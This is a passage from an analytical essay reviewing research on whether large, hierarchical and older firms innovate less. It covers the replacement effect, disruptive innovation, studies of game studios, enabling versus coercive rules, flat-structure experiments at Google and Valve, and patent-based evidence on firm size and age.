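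### The threat from a rival

The incumbent in the example turns down the new product because it expects to keep earning 100 if it does nothing. Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent in the monopolist's market. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered the case where a rival can. If the rival will otherwise launch the product and take the whole market, the incumbent will earn zero if it does nothing, so developing the product gains it 130, the same as the rival would gain.

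The incumbent may even have more to gain than the rival. Suppose the old product could still compete with the new one, and competition would lower prices, leaving the entrant with a profit of 60 and the incumbent with 30. The entrant would then spend up to 60 to win the patent. The incumbent would spend up to 100, because it would earn 130 as the only seller but 30 if it had to compete with the entrant.

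This result depends on strong conditions, which Gilbert lists in his later survey. For example, the firm that spends most must be almost certain to win the patent, and the patent must block every other way into the market. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, added that the winner must be unable to sell the patent. If the winner can sell it, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race.

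Most incumbents are neither perfectly safe nor certain to be replaced. If executives believe that a rival will launch the product with probability *q*, they can expect to keep 100 × (1 − *q*) by doing nothing. Launching first gains them 130 − 100 × (1 − *q*), or 30 + 100*q*. If development costs 50, the project is worthwhile when *q* is above 20%. An incumbent that ignores a new product may have judged the threat to be smaller than that, perhaps wrongly.

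This calculation leaves out the chance that the incumbent's own research fails. The economist Jennifer Reinganum included that chance in a 1983 model, which Gilbert summarises, and found that an incumbent invests less than a challenger when the new technology would make the old one obsolete. But Gilbert notes that when the old technology remains a close substitute, one can easily construct examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the challenger.

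The theory therefore predicts that firms put less effort into innovation when they feel safe than when they feel threatened. It does not predict that incumbents generally stop innovating, and many don't. Kiedaisch cites a 2014 review by Le Bas and Scellato that classified 25 of 33 studies as finding that firms' innovation was highly persistent, though this figure does not separate radical from incremental innovation. Clancy and Dyèvre's *Big firms have different incentives* gives Google's slow start with chatbots, which threatened its search advertising, as a possible example of the replacement effect.

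### Savings that grow with sales

Size can also influence what a firm invents when no existing profit is at risk. *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) showed that large firms' advantage in spreading the cost of an improvement over everything they sell can explain why they do more research than smaller firms in their industry but get less from each dollar. Many earlier studies had found this pattern, and readers often concluded from it that size brings no advantage in research.

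Clancy and Dyèvre give the example of a process that makes each car $1 cheaper to build. The process is worth $10,000 to a firm that expects to sell 10,000 cars, and $1 million to a firm that expects to sell a million. If there are three such improvements, which cost $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000 to develop, the small firm develops only the first. The large firm develops all three, spending $555,000 to save $3 million. Its average cost per improvement is $185,000, 37 times the small firm's, but each improvement saves more than it costs. Someone who looked only at improvements per dollar might wrongly conclude that bureaucracy had made the large firm bad at research.

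The advantage is greater for new processes than for new products. A companion paper, *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996), argues that new processes are harder to sell to others and lead to less growth than new products, so their value depends mostly on the firm's existing output. A new product can bring in new customers, so its value depends less on current sales. Clancy and Dyèvre cite two studies consistent with this. In American survey data from 1979 to 1989, larger firms devoted a greater share of their research to processes. Among listed American companies between 1976 and 2020, those with more process patents than product patents tended to be larger.

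These studies do not show that large firms avoid exploratory work, because a new process can also be radical. They do give another reason to distrust patent counts, which understate what large firms achieve if those firms do more process work and patent less of it. In a 1994 survey of American manufacturers' research laboratories, 35% considered patents effective for protecting new products, but only 23% for new processes.

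### Routine and risky work under one roof

In *Agency Costs and Innovation* (1988), the economist Bengt Holmström considers how a firm should reward its staff when it does both routine and innovative work. He starts from the observation that small firms seem to produce more than their share of significant innovations, though he accepts that the evidence is debatable and that small firms could be innovating too much.

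His simplest model has one employee and one project. The firm sees the result but not the effort, and the result depends partly on luck. If the firm pays the employee a share of the result, a larger share encourages more effort but also exposes the employee to more luck, for which a cautious person wants compensation. The best share is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + *r* × *k* × *σ*²)

where *r* is the employee's dislike of risk, *k* measures how quickly extra effort becomes costly, and *σ*² is the variance due to luck. If *r* × *k* is 1, a routine project with a variance of 0.25 calls for a share of 80%. A research project with a variance of 4 calls for only 20%. Even a perfectly run firm would therefore tie pay only loosely to the results of research.

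Incentives are hard to set when the same people do both routine work and research. If the firm pays 80% on routine results and 20% on research results, people will spend their time on the routine work. Lowering the routine share weakens the routine work, and raising the research share makes employees carry more risk than they want. Holmström concludes that it is cheaper to give risky projects to one group and routine ones to another. Separate teams may not be enough, because a more senior manager still has to divide attention between them.

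A large firm also struggles to reward employees as a start-up does. If an employee received all the profit from an invention while the employer paid for the equipment and colleagues, the employee would have a strong incentive to start expensive projects. The firm could charge for these things, but it rarely knows their true cost. Buying a start-up doesn't solve the problem either, since the start-up usually loses its separate share price, which had reflected its managers' performance. After General Motors bought the computer services company EDS, it kept a separate class of shares tied to EDS's results. The managers of the two companies then argued over what EDS should charge its new owner, and Holmström thought the new share price reflected the work of EDS's managers less well than the old one had.

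Holmström uses these measurement problems to explain bureaucracy. Where results are a poor guide to performance, bosses must rely on their own judgement, so subordinates flatter them and trade favours. The firm responds with written rules, promotion by seniority and approvals from higher up. Holmström agrees with Sah and Stiglitz that a series of approvals makes it harder for unfamiliar projects to get through. But he thinks the rules are a reasonable way to limit favouritism, so a firm that simply abolished them would get more of it. He recommends giving innovative departments more independence and financial responsibility, but only in firms whose products are becoming obsolete.

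Holmström's paper is theoretical and does not test any of this. He is also unsure how much of the problem originates inside the firm. Investors cannot see which projects managers choose, so managers may favour quick returns to impress them. He expects this to be worse in large firms, because they are more often listed on a stock exchange and can move money between more activities without investors seeing it.

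### Customers who do not want the new product

In Holmström's account, the firm has trouble rewarding research. Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower thought that a firm's best customers could steer it away from new markets even if it had no such trouble. Their study of computer disk drive makers, *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms* (1996), found that the leading firms successfully developed even radical technologies when their existing customers wanted them, but failed with simpler technologies whose first buyers were in new markets.

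Makers of 14-inch drives, for example, sold them to mainframe manufacturers, who did not need the smaller 8-inch drives. Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), as excerpted on the website book excerptise, describes the established firms as "held captive by customers". These firms kept increasing the capacity of their 14-inch drives by 22% a year, as their customers wanted, and were late to enter the market where 8-inch drives first sold. In 1980 Seagate introduced 5.25-inch drives, which held only 5 or 10 megabytes and did not interest minicomputer makers.

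Such a product can gradually lose staff and funds without senior managers ever rejecting it, because a company has more ideas than money and projects with known customers attract the support. Bower and Christensen (1995) write in *Harvard Business Review* that asking whether customers want a product, how big its market will be and whether it will make money is how "a well-managed company should operate". Asking these questions also leads the company to neglect a market that does not exist yet.

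The neglected product can later become good enough for the original customers. For example, a small drive might start with one-fifth of the capacity they need. If its capacity grows by 50% a year while their needs grow by 20%, it catches up in a little over seven years. By then the incumbents have to learn to make a product that the entrants already make well.

Christensen called such products "disruptive", which readers often take to mean technically advanced. *Case Article—Seagate–Quantum* quotes a 2003 warning by Christensen and Michael Raynor against confusing "disruptive" with "breakthrough". In the disk-drive study, the leading firms struggled with unfamiliar customers rather than difficult technology.

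The evidence for the theory is narrow, despite its fame. Christensen's early research was mainly about disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s, and few researchers have tested the theory with statistics, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* The published tests do not confirm the theory. They suggest that complete disruptions are rare and that most managers respond effectively to the threat.

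Christensen replied that statistical measures are too crude and that detailed cases support him. He is partly right, because datasets rarely record whether a product first sold to customers the incumbent did not serve. But cases chosen because a famous firm failed cannot show how many well-run firms faced the same threat and survived. The disk-drive study is good evidence that customers can steer a capable firm away from a new market, but it gives little indication of how often this ruins the firm.

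### Redesigns that established firms misread

Some incumbents invest in the new technology and still fail. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) studied makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that help print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They collected data on sales and research costs for every product development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. Four times, a new generation of aligner used largely the same technologies but changed how the parts worked together, which they call architectural innovation. Portable fans would be an architectural innovation for a maker of large ceiling fans, because they also have a motor, blades and controls but fit them together differently.

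| Generation of machine | Largest seller | Its share of that generation | Its share of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligners | Cobilt | 44% | under 1% |
| Proximity aligners | Canon | 67% | 21% |
| Scanning projection aligners | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 10% |
| First-generation steppers | GCA | 55% | 12% |

These are shares of sales up to 1986, when second-generation steppers were still new, so GCA's 12% might have changed later. In nearly every case the established firm had invested heavily in the next generation. The replacement effect would have discouraged that investment, so it cannot be the main explanation.

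Henderson and Clark describe the failure of Kasper Instruments, which made contact aligners. These machines press a patterned mask against the wafer, while proximity aligners hold it a small distance away. The mechanism that sets this gap had hardly mattered in contact aligners, but image quality in proximity aligners depended on it. In 1973 Kasper offered a machine with a proximity setting, using a slightly modified version of its old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in how they processed their wafers, the usual cause of trouble with contact aligners. Its staff then examined Canon's better machine and dismissed it as "merely a copy" of their own.

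GCA later called Nikon's improved stepper a copy too. Nikon had improved how the components worked together, but few GCA engineers were responsible for this because GCA had organised them by component.

Firms in this industry were much smaller than the carmakers Clark had studied earlier, so size alone is unlikely to explain their failures. But the division of work inside GCA clearly mattered, and a manager responsible for the whole machine might have helped. Henderson and Clark mention other causes, including repeated changes of top management at Kasper. They chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of what they wanted to study.

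### Why markets reward firms that are hard to change

Henderson and Clark refer to an older and more general argument by the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman. *Structural inertia and organizational change* (1984) argues that customers, investors and public authorities prefer organisations that deliver consistent quality and can account for their decisions. Organisations do this by keeping their procedures and division of responsibilities much the same from day to day, which also makes them hard to change. Unreliable organisations fail more often, so the survivors tend to be both reliable and slow to change, which can happen even if no manager chose to be cautious.

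They expected this inertia to increase with size and age, and a major reorganisation to make a firm more likely to fail for a time, because its staff would have to learn new routines. They used "inertia" to mean slowness compared with the surrounding market, so the same firm could be flexible enough in one decade and too rigid in the next. Their argument is a reason for caution about flattening, since a firm that scraps its procedures to become more inventive may lose the reliability its customers pay for.

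### Telling the two explanations apart

Large firms may innovate less for economic reasons or because of their layers of management, and much of the evidence fits both explanations. Clancy and Dyèvre describe a 2023 study by Akcigit and Goldschlag, who matched inventors hired by large, old firms with similar inventors hired by young ones. Those who joined the large firms applied for 6% fewer patents but earned 13% more. Managers at the large firms may have obstructed them, or the firms may have paid them well to make improvements that are harder to patent.

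Comparisons between projects are more useful, because a long chain of approval should hold back risky projects of every kind, while the replacement effect should hold back only those that compete with the firm's own products. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) found that pharmaceutical companies were more likely to immediately abandon a drug project they had acquired if it overlapped with one they already had. General bureaucratic caution would not explain why the overlap mattered. Clancy and Dyèvre note that this goes beyond Arrow's argument, since these companies paid for competing projects and then stopped them.

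The disk-drive study also counts against the simple view that management layers block radical work in general. If they did, the leading firms should have failed with radical technologies for existing customers too, but they succeeded with those under the same managers.

Changes over time could also help separate the explanations. If a serious competitor appears and a firm quickly starts more exploratory projects without changing its hierarchy, its earlier caution was probably economic. If it starts more after removing layers, while its products, customers and competitors stay the same, the layers were probably limiting exploration. If Holmström or Christensen is right, a separate unit with its own budget and customers should help the firm explore, even if the unit has several layers of its own.

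Who stops a project is also evidence of why it was stopped, but this evidence is easy to misread. A chief executive who understands a proposal and rejects it to protect existing sales is making an economic choice. A middle manager may reject it out of ignorance or career worries, but may also be protecting existing sales, as the chief executive would have done. An engineer's complaint that "my manager killed it" doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

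Holmström's theory also implies that simple comparisons between firms can mislead. A firm that adds a large routine business would acquire more rules and approvals, and its incentives for research would weaken. It would then have more management layers and less exploratory innovation than a small research company, even if the layers did no harm. A fair test has to compare firms that do a similar mix of work.

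## The view that innovation needs managers and rules

Researchers who defend managers point out that having an idea is only the start of an innovation. Somebody must find money and staff for it, stop two teams from building the same thing, and decide what to leave out so that the team can finish. In a firm without managers, they argue, this work either goes undone or falls to whoever has the most influence.

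### Good and bad managers in computer games

Computer games allow a fairly clean comparison because studios do similar work and publish the names of the people who made each game. Mollick (2012), in *People and process, suits and innovators*, used these credits to compare two roles. The designer invents a game and guides the team that builds it. The producer assigns people to tasks, deals with the firm's management and has to deliver the game on time and within budget. Mollick treats producers as middle managers, although they lead projects and, in a small studio, may report directly to the owner.

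Mollick took the credits from MobyGames, a database that volunteers fill in and check, and the American sales figures for PC games from a market research firm. He found both for 1,970 games sold between 1994 and 2006, and kept the 854 whose designers and producers had worked on more than one game and with different combinations of colleagues. These games earned just over $4 billion and involved 537 producers, 739 designers and 395 firms.

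People's moves between teams and firms make it possible to separate their effects. Suppose a producer makes games at two studios, with a different designer each time. If both games sell better than the other games by those studios and designers, the model gives the producer credit for the difference. It does this for everyone at once:

log(revenue) = known features of the game + producer + designer + firm + unexplained remainder

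The known features are the size of the team, the year, the genre, the publisher's experience, and whether the game is a sequel or uses a licence, such as one from a film. If a game has two producers, each counts for half. The model then estimates how much each of the other terms varies from game to game.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | Share when only people who changed firms count | Revenue at one standard deviation above average |
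|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | 0.096 | 22.3% | 24.1% | 2.0 times the average |
| Firms | 0.092 | 21.3% | 15.5% | 2.0 times |
| Designers | 0.032 | 7.4% | 6.3% | 1.5 times |
| Unexplained | 0.211 | 49.0% | 54.1% | |

The variances come from Mollick's 2011 working paper, which gives the unexplained share as 43.1%, apparently by mistake, since 0.431 is the sum of the four variances. The last column converts the variances back from logarithms. Revenue is roughly double the usual amount when the producer is better than about five in six other producers, and about one and a half times the usual amount when the designer ranks equally high among designers.

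Mollick suggests that producers matter so much because they help decide which ideas get resources, and because a good producer can help a designer cut an ambitious plan down to something the team can build. A weak producer may fail to turn even a better design into a product.

These results support choosing producers carefully, but they do not show that studios should hire more of them. If some producers double a game's revenue and others halve it, producers will explain a lot of the variation in revenue even if the typical producer adds nothing. The numbers in the table are also consistent with the view that managers ruin projects.

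Revenue is also a poor measure of novelty. A producer who steers a team towards a safe game with wide appeal will do better in this model than a designer whose strange game sells badly but inspires later ones. The small share for designers is therefore weak evidence of who makes games original.

Studios may also give their best producers the most promising games. Mollick replies that a game's designer usually has the idea, which largely determines who works on it, and that the result holds for people who changed firms, whose new employers know less about them. This weakens the objection, although a producer with several hits will have a reputation anywhere. The estimates are also imprecise. The difference between producers and designers is less than twice its approximate standard error, so it could be much smaller than estimated.

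### More layers, slightly lower ratings and higher sales

In *The myth of the flat start-up*, Lee (2022) also studied computer games and looked directly at the number of management layers. Lee distinguishes creative success (novelty) from commercial success (profit). He expected flat start-ups to be better at producing ideas but worse at turning them into products, because their few managers would have too many people to direct and everyone else would drift into power struggles and fruitless exploration.

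His data on game start-ups supported both predictions. Across studios responsible for more than 190,000 games, each additional layer of management was associated with customer ratings about 1% lower and global sales 14% higher, according to a book excerpt by Martin Gonzalez and Joshua Yellin in Fast Company Middle East, *Why it's dangerous to have a company without hierarchy*.

Gonzalez and Yellin call this a big gain for a very small loss, but the two percentages are hard to compare because ratings vary much less than sales. Average ratings may also miss what matters most for exploratory work, since a studio that makes four poor games and one masterpiece could have the same average as one that makes five decent sequels. The estimates are correlations, and a studio whose games sell well can afford more managers, so some of the 14% may reflect success that came before the management layers.

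Lee told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that the most successful firms that begin flat usually start adding levels of management at about 20 or 30 employees. He advises founders to plan the hierarchy before then, because they find it hard to introduce one while busy with the product. Early employees may also leave if they joined because the firm had no bosses.

A firm can also hire managers too soon. In *When do startups scale?*, Lee and Kim (2024) studied when start-ups move from mainly testing an idea to committing money and people to expanding it. Firms do not announce this shift, so Lee and Kim dated it by a firm's first job posting for a manager or a salesperson. Their data covered 6.3 million job postings by more than 38,000 American start-ups founded after 2010.

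On average, the start-ups reached this point after four years. Those that did so within six to 12 months of founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and no more likely to be sold or listed on a stock market. Early scalers also ran fewer A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to different versions of a product. Lee and Kim think these firms committed to a business idea before learning whether it worked.

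This does not contradict Lee's earlier result, since a manager can help a team deliver a product that people want but cannot make people want it. It also does not show that the managers caused the failures, because hiring a salesperson counts as scaling too, and a firm that expands in its first year may have impatient investors or be short of money. The lesson about timing applies better to a company looking for its first product than to one with thousands of staff.

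### How middle managers get new projects accepted

Robert Burgelman found managers doing much more than passing or rejecting proposals, which is all they can do in the approval chains that Sah and Stiglitz described. In the 1970s he studied six projects inside a large American technology company that had created a separate division for new businesses. He interviewed 61 people and followed the projects for almost a year.

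Burgelman found that most of the ideas came from people at the operational level, acting on their own initiative. Top executives had trouble deciding what to do with these ideas because they did not fit the company's strategy. Middle managers connected the people at the operational level with the top executives.

In a 2015 review of his own book, *Inside Corporate Innovation*, Burgelman described how this worked. Somebody first links a technical possibility to a need. A "product champion" then pushes the project until it becomes a small business. Next, a more senior manager who oversees such projects argues for it to top management, which Burgelman calls organisational championing. If this succeeds, the executives change the official strategy to include what the company is already doing. Employees may then think the executives had planned the new business from the start.

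A champion can make a large difference when a project needs many approvals. In the earlier example, each of four reviewers passed only 60% of good exploratory projects, so 13% survived. If the first reviewer became a champion and raised the chance of approval at each later step to 85%, about 37% would survive. Removing that manager might therefore stop more exploratory projects than it saved, unless the firm also removed the other approvals. But a champion can be just as persuasive about a bad project, and the managers Jackall studied had strong reasons to promote whatever would help their careers.

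The six projects came from one firm, so they show how the process can work but not how common it is. *Raising Radicals*, a study of 136 new ventures inside large American companies, found that innovative ventures could also have champions at the top. In some cases one person both promoted the product and protected it inside the company. Burgelman himself warns against equating projects from below with radical technology. A new microprocessor cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but it was incremental because the company already knew how to make one.

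Quy Nguyen Huy, a professor at the business school INSEAD, made a stronger claim for middle managers in 2001. strategy+business' *Middle Managers Deserve More Respect* reports that in a large telecommunications company, 80% of the projects that executives started fell short or failed, while 80% of those that middle managers started succeeded and earned $300 million in profit. According to the World Economic Forum (2015), Huy thought that middle managers often have good entrepreneurial ideas to offer if anyone will listen, and are far better than most senior executives at using informal networks.

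The two success rates are not directly comparable. Executives tend to start larger changes that cut across departments, while a middle manager may propose only what looks achievable. Middle managers also carry out much of what executives start, so they may be partly responsible for those failures. The rates may also differ because employees cooperate more readily with a manager they know. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Middle managers matter* (2017) reports a study in which employees supported changes initiated by middle managers more than changes initiated by top managers, particularly when top managers then carried out the middle managers' changes.

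### Rules that help and rules that control

Written rules also have defenders. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, Adler and Borys (1996) argue that researchers had focused too much on how many rules a firm has and too little on what kind. They distinguish "enabling" rules, which help people do their work well, from "coercive" rules, which force effort and obedience from people whom managers do not trust.

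Adler and Borys take the idea from the design of machines. In the 1970s Xerox's photocopiers became so complicated that office workers walked away from paper jams instead of trying to clear them. Xerox redesigned the machines so that users could see what had gone wrong and fix it themselves, rather than keep trying to build a copier that never jammed. Adler and Borys think managers can write procedures the same way, assuming that problems will occur and that the people doing the work can deal with them.

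One firm they studied had a product development manual that required certain documents at each stage. For each document, the manual included the best example so far from an earlier project rather than a blank form. Teams competed to have their documents chosen for the next edition, and engineers had a reason to keep the manual open on their desks.

Another firm was proud of its certificate under ISO 9000, an international quality standard. Its engineers wrote the procedures and handed them to other employees, who had to sign them like contracts. The procedures did not explain why each step was necessary. Managers said the signatures would help them trace quality problems, but employees saw them as a way for their superiors to avoid blame. The employees secretly worked around the procedures, so the written record no longer matched what they did.

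The difference does not depend on strictness. At NUMMI, a car plant in California that used Toyota's production methods, workers followed very detailed instructions, but they timed the work and wrote the instructions together with their supervisors. If someone departed from them, either that person needed more training or the instructions needed improvement. Adler and Borys therefore treat the amount of formalisation and its type as separate questions, which gives four kinds of organisation:

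| | Enabling | Coercive |
|---|---|---|
| Few written rules | Organic | Autocratic |
| Many written rules | Enabling bureaucracy | Mechanistic |

Burns and Stalker's organic and mechanistic firms occupy opposite corners of this table. The other two corners help explain why removing rules can disappoint people. A firm that scraps its procedures but keeps distrustful managers becomes autocratic, and its staff then depend on the boss's mood rather than on written procedures.

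Rules can also allow exceptions safely. At one company, engineers in a hurry were secretly skipping steps in the procedure for changing existing products. A task force found that some of these steps were unnecessary in certain cases. It replaced the single procedure with four and explained how to choose between them, so engineers could take the shortcuts openly.

A well-designed rule can still fail if managers misuse it. One company introduced a system to track the progress of engineering changes. Within months, some managers were using it to pressure their own engineers and embarrass rival departments. A senior manager stepped in and said that the procedures should be "used as tools, not weapons". Adler and Borys think enabling rules depend on employees and managers sharing goals to a fair degree, and on reasonably secure jobs. Workers who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to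 report faster ways of working.

Most of the evidence in their article concerns how employees feel about their work, and only some concerns innovation. They cite a 1991 review by Fariborz Damanpour in which manufacturers and other for-profit businesses with more formalisation tended to innovate more. The relationship was negative in most studies of service and non-profit organisations, and for innovations of wider scope. They also describe electronics companies, such as Motorola, that combined detailed procedures with high levels of innovation, but say that similar procedures at Texas Instruments became coercive in the early 1980s.

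Researchers risk calling rules "enabling" only after seeing that they worked. They can avoid this by classifying the rules before looking at results, for example by checking whether users helped write them or can see the reasons for them. Adler and Borys propose such criteria, but their article does not test whether firms that meet them produce more new products.

### Firms that tried to do without managers

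In Google's early years, its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin removed the engineering managers and had a few hundred people report to one vice-president, Wayne Rosing. They wanted ideas to develop quickly, as they had in graduate school. The experiment lasted a few months, according to Fast Company Middle East. Employees went straight to the founders with questions about expenses and minor quarrels. Some projects could not get resources, others duplicated one another, and engineers wanted more feedback and career advice.

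A manager with 300 direct reports and a 40-hour week has eight minutes a week for each person and no time for anything else. The experiment shows that several hundred direct reports were too many for one manager, even when they were talented engineers. It is much weaker evidence about milder changes, such as most of the management cuts at technology companies since 2023.

Some engineers at Google still doubted that managers were useful, so a few years later the company's analysts studied the question in Project Oxygen, which David Garvin described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2013. They compared managers who scored high in subordinates' ratings and performance reviews with those who scored lowest. Teams with high-scoring managers lost fewer people and were more satisfied, including with innovation. The analysts then used interviews to draw up a list of eight habits of good managers, with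 coaching first and technical skill last.

Like Mollick's study, Project Oxygen doesn't show whether teams do better with managers than without them, because it compared good managers with bad ones. Satisfaction is also a weak measure of innovation, and people may rate a manager highly because their project is going well. Still, the results gave Google something specific to teach its managers, which a general argument for or against hierarchy would not have done.

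Valve, a game company founded in 1996, went further and did so for longer. It had more than a hundred employees and no managers. Employees chose their own projects, and could switch projects at any time or start new ones. According to its 2012 handbook, their desks had wheels so that they could move to another team. Valve made some of the most admired games of its time and built Steam, a very profitable online shop for games, so a firm can clearly innovate without managers.

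Valve did have ways of controlling people, however. Colleagues ranked one another's contributions, and the rankings affected pay. According to the World Economic Forum, Gianpiero Petriglieri, also at INSEAD, responded to another company's attempt to abolish managers by arguing that control becomes more pervasive once everyone exercises it. He added that people have to sort out problems among themselves instead of passing them up to managers. Jeri Ellsworth, a hardware engineer whom Valve dismissed in 2013, said the company had a hidden layer of powerful people and reminded her of high school.

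Valve released few large new games in the following years. In 2020 it acknowledged that its structure had made it hard for projects to gather momentum, because employees had to persuade colleagues to leave other work and join them. It finished *Half-Life: Alyx* that year after setting common short-term goals for the studio. The structure may not be the whole explanation, because Steam earned money from other companies' games, so Valve could afford to release few of its own with or without managers.

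More than forty years before Ellsworth's complaint, the American feminist writer Jo Freeman described similar hidden hierarchies in her essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*. The essay, which began as a talk in 1970, was about women's liberation groups that rejected formal leaders. Freeman argued that any group of people who work together for long develops a structure, whether or not they admit it. Friends talk between meetings, trust one another's opinions and arrive already half agreed, even if they are not plotting anything. But outsiders do not know how decisions are made, and nobody can remove the leaders because they hold no official position.

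Lee reports something similar in start-ups. He told Knowledge at Wharton that in flat firms, male employees, who are usually the majority, tend to gain informal influence and take the most promising projects. He and other researchers ran an experiment with 8,000 job candidates. When a start-up advertised a flat structure, the proportion of women among its applicants fell by 25%. This suggests that many candidates do not expect a firm without bosses to be equal, though the experiment did not measure how those firms would have treated women.

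Freeman wanted groups to give named people specific tasks, hold them to account, rotate the jobs and share information widely. She was not defending tall hierarchies, and she accepted that an unstructured group could get things done if it was small, had a narrow task and consisted of people who knew one another's work well. A start-up of ten engineers may meet all three conditions, but it is likely to stop meeting them as it hires.

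Some larger firms may manage with fewer bosses because their employees share strong beliefs about how to work. Minnaar (2025) reports in *Big Data Confirms It* that Arianna Marchetti and Phanish Puranam compared companies using 40 million professional profiles and 1.5 million employee reviews, and found stronger cultures in those with fewer managers. Minnaar, who campaigns for self-management, concludes that a firm cannot remove hierarchy without replacing it with something else. The correlation could also arise because firms with strong cultures never needed many managers. Either way, a company that copies a flat structure without the shared habits behind it should not expect the same results, and a company that doubles its staff in a year has little time to pass those habits on.

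## Do firms innovate less as they grow and age?

People who blame managers and people who blame profits from existing products both assume that firms become less inventive as they grow. Researchers have tested this assumption by comparing thousands of firms, mostly by their patents.

The results only partly support the popular claim that firms innovate less as they grow and age. Larger firms produce more innovation in total, though a slightly smaller share of their patents becomes influential. Older firms patent more but build more on their own past work. The clearest evidence of a large decline comes from firms that went public, which is a separate change from growing or aging.

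### Larger firms

In 1992 Fariborz Damanpour combined the results of 20 published studies and found that larger organisations tended to innovate more. Size was more strongly linked to putting innovations into use than to starting them. César Camisón-Zornoza and colleagues combined 53 studies in 2004 and also found a positive relationship. Many studies of this kind count the new products and methods an organisation adopts, including those it buys from others. An organisation with more departments has more chances to adopt something, so these reviews are weak evidence about originality.

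Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, looked at inventions instead. They matched American patents to Census Bureau employment records and found 23,927 firms that obtained at least one patent between 1982 and 1997. The middle half of these firms had about 17 to 370 employees.

Patents per employee fell steeply with size and were 0.56 standard deviations lower at firms with 370 employees than at firms with 17. Part of this drop comes from the sample, which included only firms with at least one patent in every five-year period in which they operated. Suppose people are equally inventive everywhere and produce one patent per 100 employees in five years. A firm of 1,000 people would have ten patents. A hundred firms of ten people would also have ten patents between them, but at least 90 would have none and be excluded. The remaining firms would show at least one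 patent per ten employees, at least ten times the large firm's rate. Akcigit and Kerr acknowledge the problem and apply the same filter to the simulated firms in their economic model, but the raw comparison still exaggerates the advantage of being small.

Their comparison of patent quality suffers less from this problem and shows a much smaller difference. They counted a patent as major if it ranked in the top tenth of its field and year for later citations by other firms. On average, about 10% of a firm's patents qualified. The share was about one percentage point lower for a firm of 370 people than for a firm of 17. By the same formula, it would be about 1.6 points lower for a firm of 10,000 than for a firm of 100. If the larger firm had 1,000 patents and a share of 9%, it would have 90 major patents, about as many as 86 small firms with ten patents each and a share of 10.5%.

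Large firms also aim their research somewhat more at what they already do. In a 2008 survey that Akcigit and Kerr used, the correlation between a firm's size and the share of its research aimed at business areas where it had no revenue was −0.16, so size accounts for only about 3% of the variation in that share (0.16²). Larger firms also cite their own patents more, partly because they have more of them to cite. But when Akcigit and Kerr simulated how often each firm would cite itself by chance, larger firms were still more likely to exceed the range expected by chance.

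Their model implies that a major innovation costs 25% more at a firm larger than 90% of the others than at the median innovative firm. It also attributes 25.7% of the economic growth that comes from innovation to new firms, 19.8% to existing firms improving their own products, and 54.5% to existing firms entering product lines they did not have before. "Existing firms" includes small ones, so these shares don't measure what large corporations contribute. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that firms stop exploring once they are established.

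Studies disagree about which firms get more from their research spending. Akcigit and Kerr cite an estimate by Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner that a dollar of venture capital in start-ups produces about three times as many patented innovations as a dollar of corporate research. Anne Marie Knott and Carl Vieregger reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2020. They argued that patent and product counts favour small firms, so they used the "research quotient", which is the percentage by which revenue rises when a firm spends 1% more on research and changes nothing else. By this measure, research productivity increased with firm size.

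A firm with $10 billion in revenue, $1 billion in research spending and a quotient of 0.12 would gain $12 million from an extra $10 million of research. A firm with $100 million in revenue, $10 million in research spending and a quotient of 0.10 would gain $100,000 from an extra $100,000. The large firm therefore gets $1.20 per extra dollar, compared with $1 for the small firm. The large firm could get this higher return even if it invented nothing very new because, as Cohen and Klepper argued, a small improvement is worth more to a firm that sells more. Knott and Vieregger's result is good evidence that research in large firms pays, but it doesn't show how much of that research is exploratory.

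### Older firms

Age is hard to separate from size, because firms that last usually grow. In a 2000 article, Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart compared semiconductor and biotechnology firms of different ages, adjusting for size. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Aging, obsolescence, and organizational innovation*, older firms obtained more patents than younger firms of similar size. But the older firms' patents drew more on the firms' own earlier work, refined older areas of technology and had less influence on later inventions elsewhere in the industry.

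Sørensen and Stuart trace both results to the same process. A firm that works on similar problems for years develops routines that make it efficient but also keep it working on those problems after the industry has moved on. Such a firm can look increasingly inventive if judged by its patent count. Both industries were changing quickly, though, and the same routines would do less harm where technology changes slowly.

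*Firm age and innovation* (Balasubramanian and Lee, 2008) supports that last point with data from Compustat, a database that mainly covers listed companies. The technical quality of patents fell with firm age, and fell more in technologically active fields. The paper also estimates how much a firm's market value rises when it devotes 10% more to research relative to its size. Each additional year of age reduced that gain by more than 3%. If the extra research would add $100 million to one company's value, it would add less than $97 million to that of a similar company a year older. If the loss compounds, about a quarter of the gain disappears in ten years.

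Market value depends on what investors believe, and *Technological Obsolescence* suggests that they are often too optimistic about ageing firms. It uses patent data to measure how far a firm's technology has gone out of date. Firms with more obsolete technology later grew much more slowly, mainly when the obsolete part was their core technology. Their shares also underperformed those of firms with less obsolete technology by 7% a year, because analysts had overestimated their profits. A young firm's core technology can also become obsolete if a rival replaces the method its founders built the firm on.

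Computer games offer a more direct test, because a sequel is clearly less exploratory than an original game. In *New blood as an elixir of youth*, Tschang and Ertug (2016) used credits and review scores from MobyGames, the database that Mollick used, to compare original games with sequels and games based on licensed material. The data covered 202 studios between 1987 and 2009. They estimated that with each year of a studio's age, review scores rose by 1.5 points for its sequels and licensed games and fell by 1.1 points for its original games.

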